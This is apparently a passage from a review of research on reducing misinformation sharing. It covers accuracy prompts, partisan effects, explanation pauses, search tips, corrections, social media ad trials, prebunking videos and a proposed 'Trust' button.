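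Testing the data twice makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance, and the team did not correct for this. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only 1.7 times more likely if the prompt worked than if it did not. The prompt had also made people more willing to share true headlines in the original experiment, but in the repeat it made them less willing to share false ones.

Most of these experiments showed people one headline at a time. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* describes a more realistic test, in which 1,524 Americans scrolled through a simulated feed that mixed news with ordinary social posts. The prompt reduced sharing of false news by 8.8%, although the improvement in discernment was barely significant (p = .05). It had no detectable effect on which posts people liked or how they treated non-news posts.

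The researchers also put purple borders around news posts for some participants, hoping to remind them where accuracy mattered. The borders made people like and share more news, whether it was true or false, so making people notice a news story does not necessarily make them check it.

### Prompts and political party

If prompts did not work for conservatives, they would be much less useful in the United States, where conservatives share more false news than liberals. Pennycook and Rand had found that the effect of prompts did not differ significantly by ideology. But in 2022, a group led by the psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in a letter to a journal that prompts had little to no effect on Republicans.

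The two sides then ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree plan and carry out together. Martel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed the data in 70 ways, varying, for example, how they measured political leaning and which participants they left out. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70. In half of the analyses, the effect was significantly stronger among Democrats or liberals.

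Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, reports that prompts reduced the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis. The teams therefore agreed that prompts have some effect on Republicans, but did not agree on whether it is smaller than the effect on Democrats. The analyses that van der Linden's side had considered most important mostly showed a smaller effect on Republicans, while Pennycook described the evidence for a difference as "pretty ambiguous". The 70 analyses used the same data, so they are not independent tests.

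Prompts work mainly on headlines that people find implausible, so a smaller effect among Republicans could mean that they found more of the false headlines believable, rather than that they care less about accuracy. Wanting a headline to be true does not seem to block the effect entirely, since Pennycook and Rand found that prompts improved discernment more for headlines that suited people's own side. They attribute this to people already being more likely to share such headlines.

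### Pausing to explain

A prompt at the start of a session leaves people to apply it themselves. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested a stronger intervention that interrupted people at every headline. 501 Americans rated how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines, half of them false. Before rating each headline, one group had to respond to the request "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false."

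On a six-point scale, people who gave explanations were less willing to share false headlines than those who didn't (1.79 compared with 2.11) and about equally willing to share true ones (2.20 compared with 2.17). Of those who gave explanations, 39% said they would probably share at least one false headline, compared with 57% of the others.

Participants had seen half of the headlines earlier in the session, when they rated their interest in reading the stories. Giving an explanation reduced their willingness to share false headlines by 0.42 points when the headlines were new, but by only 0.22 points when they were repeated. This fits the finding that judging a claim's truth helps most when people do it the first time they see the claim.

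It is unclear how much the pause itself mattered. Writing an explanation takes time, but it also makes people search their memory and may reveal how little they know about the story. The question could also suggest to people that the task is about accuracy. Fazio lists these possibilities and notes that the experiment cannot separate them. In the deadline experiments, extra time alone improved people's judgement of headlines only slightly, so having to find a reason probably did more than the delay. Researchers could test this by making one group wait as long as another group takes to write, but few have studied plain delays.

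Writing 24 explanations is also more work than most interventions of this kind require. Twelve of the 253 people who started in the explanation group dropped out, compared with five of the 265 in the other group. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but users of a real platform could also leave, or type a few meaningless words to get past the question.

### Tips on how to search

Advice on searching should make a check more likely to succeed. If people weigh effort against its likely benefit, this advice should have more effect on those who are also paid for correct answers, because each improvement in their chance of being right earns them more.

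Panizza and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 5,387 British participants in total. Each person judged whether one Facebook post about science was valid, and could leave the page to look for evidence. Some first saw a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and looking past the first few search results before choosing one. Others could double their fee of 70 pence by judging the post correctly. In the second experiment, with 3,003 people, one group had both:

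| | Correct judgements | Average score (1 to 6) | Typical time on the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.6% | 3.96 | 33 s |
| Pop-up | 66.2% | 4.07 | 34 s |
| Payment | 71.2% | 4.20 | 48 s |
| Both | 72.9% | 4.29 | 58 s |

The score also reflected how confident people were, so a correct "definitely valid" scored higher than a hesitant correct answer. Payment improved both the score and the share of correct judgements. The pop-up slightly improved the score but had no reliable effect on the share of correct judgements.

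The pop-up had a larger effect on how people searched. The researchers' estimates imply that about 4% of participants used both recommended techniques with neither payment nor the pop-up, 7% with payment, 11% with the pop-up, and 20% with payment and the pop-up together. The combination added about 16 percentage points, more than the roughly 10 points from adding the separate effects. The effort-based account predicts this pattern, although the researchers had built their statistical model on the assumption that the two interventions would multiply the odds of searching. The data were consistent with that assumption but do not prove it.

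The effects of payment and the pop-up on accuracy added together, with no sign of a similar boost. Even with both interventions, about 80% of people did not use the techniques, so better searching could raise average accuracy only a little.

Participants reported their own searching, but Panizza and colleagues also tracked whether they left the page. In the second experiment, 22% of comparison-group participants who said they had used the techniques had never left the page. The proportion was lower in the other groups, so exaggeration does not explain why those groups reported more searching.

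In the first experiment, people who saw the pop-up used the techniques for 20% of posts from unknown sources, but for only 6.7% of posts from sources that most people trusted. Checking trusted sources less often is a sensible way to save effort if those sources are reliable. The result also shows that advice on how to check does not make people check claims they have little reason to doubt. Since searches can mislead, tips that only encourage more searching could do harm.

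General tips can help even when people do not search. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Africa*, studied Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria, who answered a chatbot's questions in Facebook's messaging app. The researchers first tried 40 combinations of interventions on 4,553 people, then tested the most promising ones on 10,683 others.

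Tips for spotting misinformation reduced people's intentions to share false posts about COVID-19 by 7.5%, and an accuracy prompt reduced them by 4.5%. The comparison group wanted to share about 44% of the false posts, so these reductions would bring the figure to about 41% with the tips and 42% with the prompt.

Tips worked better than the prompt for a group of users who tended to have less digital and scientific knowledge. For the other users, who knew more, the prompt seemed to work better, but the difference was less clear. This makes sense if people need advice when they lack a skill and a reminder to use it when they have it. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

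A tip's content may matter less for sharing than for belief. *Unbundling digital media literacy tips* (2026) tested tips separately in two experiments and found that nearly all improved discernment in sharing. Only tips about a post's source helped people judge which posts were accurate, because the source was a good guide to the truth in those experiments. Tips that encouraged general scepticism did not help with this. A tip can apparently act as an accuracy prompt whatever it recommends, but it needs to point to a useful clue to improve what people believe.

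### Supplying the answer

A correction saves people from searching, but they may remember the falsehood and forget the correction. In 2000, a rumour spread online that imported bananas carried flesh-eating bacteria. The US Centers for Disease Control set up a hotline to reassure people, and the *Los Angeles Times* explained how the hoax had spread. According to Schwarz and colleagues, these efforts made some people more likely to believe the story, and people later misremembered the sources of the correction as sources of the rumour.

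Schwarz and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment by Ian Skurnik and others, who told people which of a series of health claims were true and which were false. People could tell them apart immediately afterwards. Three days later, they tended to think any claim they had seen was true. They were also more likely to accept a false claim if they had been told three times that it was false than if they had been told once.

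In another study, students read a flyer that listed myths and facts about flu. Within half an hour, they remembered some of the myths as facts. They also reported less intention to get vaccinated than students who had read only the facts or had read nothing about flu.

Schwarz and colleagues conclude from such evidence that repeating the truth is usually better than mentioning the myth. They recommend explaining the facts step by step in plain language, with pictures that make them easy to imagine. If a correction has to mention the myth, it should explain how the myth arose. For example, saying that the research linking vaccines to autism was fraudulent should work better than just calling the link discredited. They also advise warning people before they see false information rather than afterwards.

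Later evidence supports only part of this advice. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, repeating a statement with a clear sign that it was false made it seem slightly less true on average, so mentioning a myth is not always harmful. The danger seems greatest when people have forgotten the correction but still find the myth familiar. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that the benefit of judging truth first had disappeared after a week, which suggests that people can reach this point quite soon. Ye and colleagues also found that general warnings made no reliable difference, so a warning probably needs to identify the false claim.

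Leaving out the myth may also make it harder for people to use the correction. In the experiments on the Moses question, studying the relevant facts did not help people notice errors in questions. Similarly, someone who has read about why vaccines are safe could fail to connect it with a false claim about an ingredient. If the correction states the claim next to the fact, readers don't have to make that connection themselves.

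Another limitation of making the truth easy to process is that the same techniques also help falsehoods. In one experiment, a photograph of the musician Nick Cave made people more likely to believe the claim it appeared with, whether that claim was that he was alive or that he was dead. Clear writing and good pictures can help a true message compete with false ones, but they do not make people better at telling them apart.

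Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, note that fact-checks generally reduce false beliefs but often do not reach the people most vulnerable to them. Fact-checks may also affect beliefs more than sharing. In the experiment in Kenya and Nigeria, fact-check labels and links to related articles had no detectable effect on whether people wanted to share false posts.

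### Adverts on Facebook and Twitter

Participants in the experiments described so far knew they were in a study when they said what they would share or believe. Lin and Pennycook describe two large trials that used advertisements to show accuracy prompts to people using social media as usual.

In early 2023, researchers at Meta ran a trial with 33 million American Facebook users. Over three weeks, half of them saw an average of 3.2 adverts about accuracy in place of ordinary ones. These included tips for thinking critically before sharing and a statement that 88% of Americans thought it important that the news they read online was accurate. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it.

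Only 6.5% of the users had shared any misinformation in the week before the trial. Among these users, the first advert reduced the chance of sharing misinformation within the next hour by 2.6%. It had no detectable effect on the others, who shared little misinformation to begin with.

The 2.6% is a relative reduction, so what it means in numbers of people depends on how many would have shared misinformation anyway. The table shows the result for 100,000 recent sharers at three assumed rates:

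| Assumed chance of sharing within the hour | Sharers without the advert | Sharers with the advert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 200 | 195 | 5 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,948 | 52 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,740 | 260 |

At the middle rate, the advert would have to reach about 1,900 recent sharers to stop one person from sharing misinformation in that hour, or about 30,000 users if the campaign did not target recent sharers. The benefit could grow, since the friends of someone who does not share a post may never see it. An extra advert is also cheap for a company that already shows people adverts.

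Over the full three weeks, the researchers found no significant reduction, even among recent sharers. This fits the idea that a reminder works only while people still have it in mind. In a survey after the trial, people who had seen the adverts did report thinking more about the accuracy of what they read on Facebook.

If reminders wear off quickly, they need to be repeated often. An academic team tested repeated reminders on Twitter with about three adverts a day for at least eight days. The adverts used 50 different videos so that users would not learn to ignore them. Three experiments included 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality content. The campaign reduced their sharing of such content by 3.7%, or by an estimated 6.3% among the roughly 60% of targeted users who saw an advert. The effect did not weaken during the campaign.

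A fourth experiment, with about 81,000 less active users who had not shared such content recently, found no effect. When the researchers combined all four experiments, the reduction was not significant. Reminders therefore seem to have some effect on people who are currently sharing misinformation, provided the reminders are frequent.

In surveys, too, Pennycook and Rand found that a prompt had a somewhat larger effect on the first four headlines than on later ones, but the effect then held steady for the rest of the session. Prompts may have looked more durable in surveys than on Facebook because a session of 20 or 30 headlines is much shorter than three weeks of ordinary browsing.

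### A video that few people saw

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested a different kind of intervention in two field studies on Twitter: a 30-second video that taught people to recognise emotionally manipulative language. Researchers call this prebunking or inoculation, because it prepares people for misleading techniques before they meet them. The studies targeted 967,640 users, some with this video and others with one about children's learning. The video about manipulation did not meaningfully change what people posted or shared.

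However, the researchers estimate that only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw their assigned video. For privacy reasons, Twitter sent the adverts to only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list, and roughly a quarter of those users watched. The researchers could not tell who had watched, so they had to compare whole groups made up mostly of people who had not seen their assigned video.

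If the video reduced the sharing of unreliable links by 5% among the people who watched it, the average reduction for the whole group would be 0.075 × 5%, or less than 0.4%, which would be very hard to detect. In the first study, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group contained an unreliable one. The studies therefore provide no evidence that the video changes behaviour, but they do not rule it out.

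Even if everyone had watched, Roozenbeek and colleagues would expect a small effect. A video can stop someone from sharing a falsehood only if that person shares by mistake, is open to this kind of help, pays attention to the video, meets a falsehood before the video's effect wears off, and would otherwise have shared it. If each condition held for half of the people who share misinformation, and the conditions were unrelated, all five would hold for only about 3% of them. By that reasoning, a 2.6% reduction on Facebook is not surprisingly small.

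They also warn that results can depend on the period researchers choose to analyse. When they compared periods around the start of their campaign, from one hour to several days, they sometimes found significant effects in opposite directions, probably by chance. This is a reason for caution about the Facebook result, which was significant after an hour but not after three weeks. But a reminder should have its largest effect in the session in which people see it, so there was also a reason to look at the first hour. The Twitter trial found a similar reduction over a longer period.

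More recent evidence on prebunking is more encouraging. van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a field study on Instagram in which the effect lasted five months. People who received the intervention were also more likely to click on a link to learn more. Earlier research on the video used by Roozenbeek and colleagues found that its effect faded within two days. The effect of learning to recognise a technique may last longer than that of a reminder, because people can use a skill later without having the lesson in mind, but the studies differ on how long it lasts.

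### Sharing less of everything

An intervention can reduce the spread of falsehoods by making people share less of everything. If 20 of every 1,000 shared posts are false, a 5% reduction in all sharing would stop one false post and 49 true ones from being shared. Users would be no better at telling true posts from false ones, and platforms would have little reason to adopt the intervention.

Accuracy prompts seem to do better than this. On Facebook, adverts with these prompts reduced the number of misinformation posts in the following hour by about 3% but had no significant effect on other posts. The Twitter results were similar, although the share of users' tweets that were low-quality did not fall significantly.

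Other interventions have been less selective. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe a study in which people who took a quiz about spotting internet trolls retweeted less of everything for a week. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* reports an experiment in which an intervention to discourage people from sharing news because it suits their own side slightly reduced the sharing of both true and false news, among both Democrats and Republicans. People who become more cautious may find it easier not to share something than to check whether it is true.

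### Rewarding accurate posts

Prompts, pauses and tips do not change what people gain from sharing. On most platforms, an interesting post earns likes and comments whether or not it is true. In one survey of social media users, 51% said they would pass on something potentially inaccurate if they thought their network would find it entertaining. Reminding these people about accuracy may not help much, because they have already considered it and decided something else matters more.

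In work published in 2026, researchers proposed adding a "Trust" button beside the "Like" button, so that users could also reward each other for accuracy. In their simulations of Facebook, people gave more trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones, and their politics had less influence on their trusts than on their likes. Participants who received trusts for accurate posts began to share more of them, even dull ones, and fewer interesting falsehoods. This effect grew with practice, whereas the effect of a reminder usually fades.

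Trusts would give people some of the feedback they usually lack when learning whether a check is worth the effort. They would also give people a reason to check that does not depend on remembering an advert.

The evidence so far comes from simulations, where participants had no friends to impress and no organised groups tried to manipulate the ratings. The button also relies on other users to judge accuracy. If they press "Trust" because a claim feels familiar or suits their side, people will learn to share what seems true to their followers, and the button may reward them for repeating a popular falsehood.
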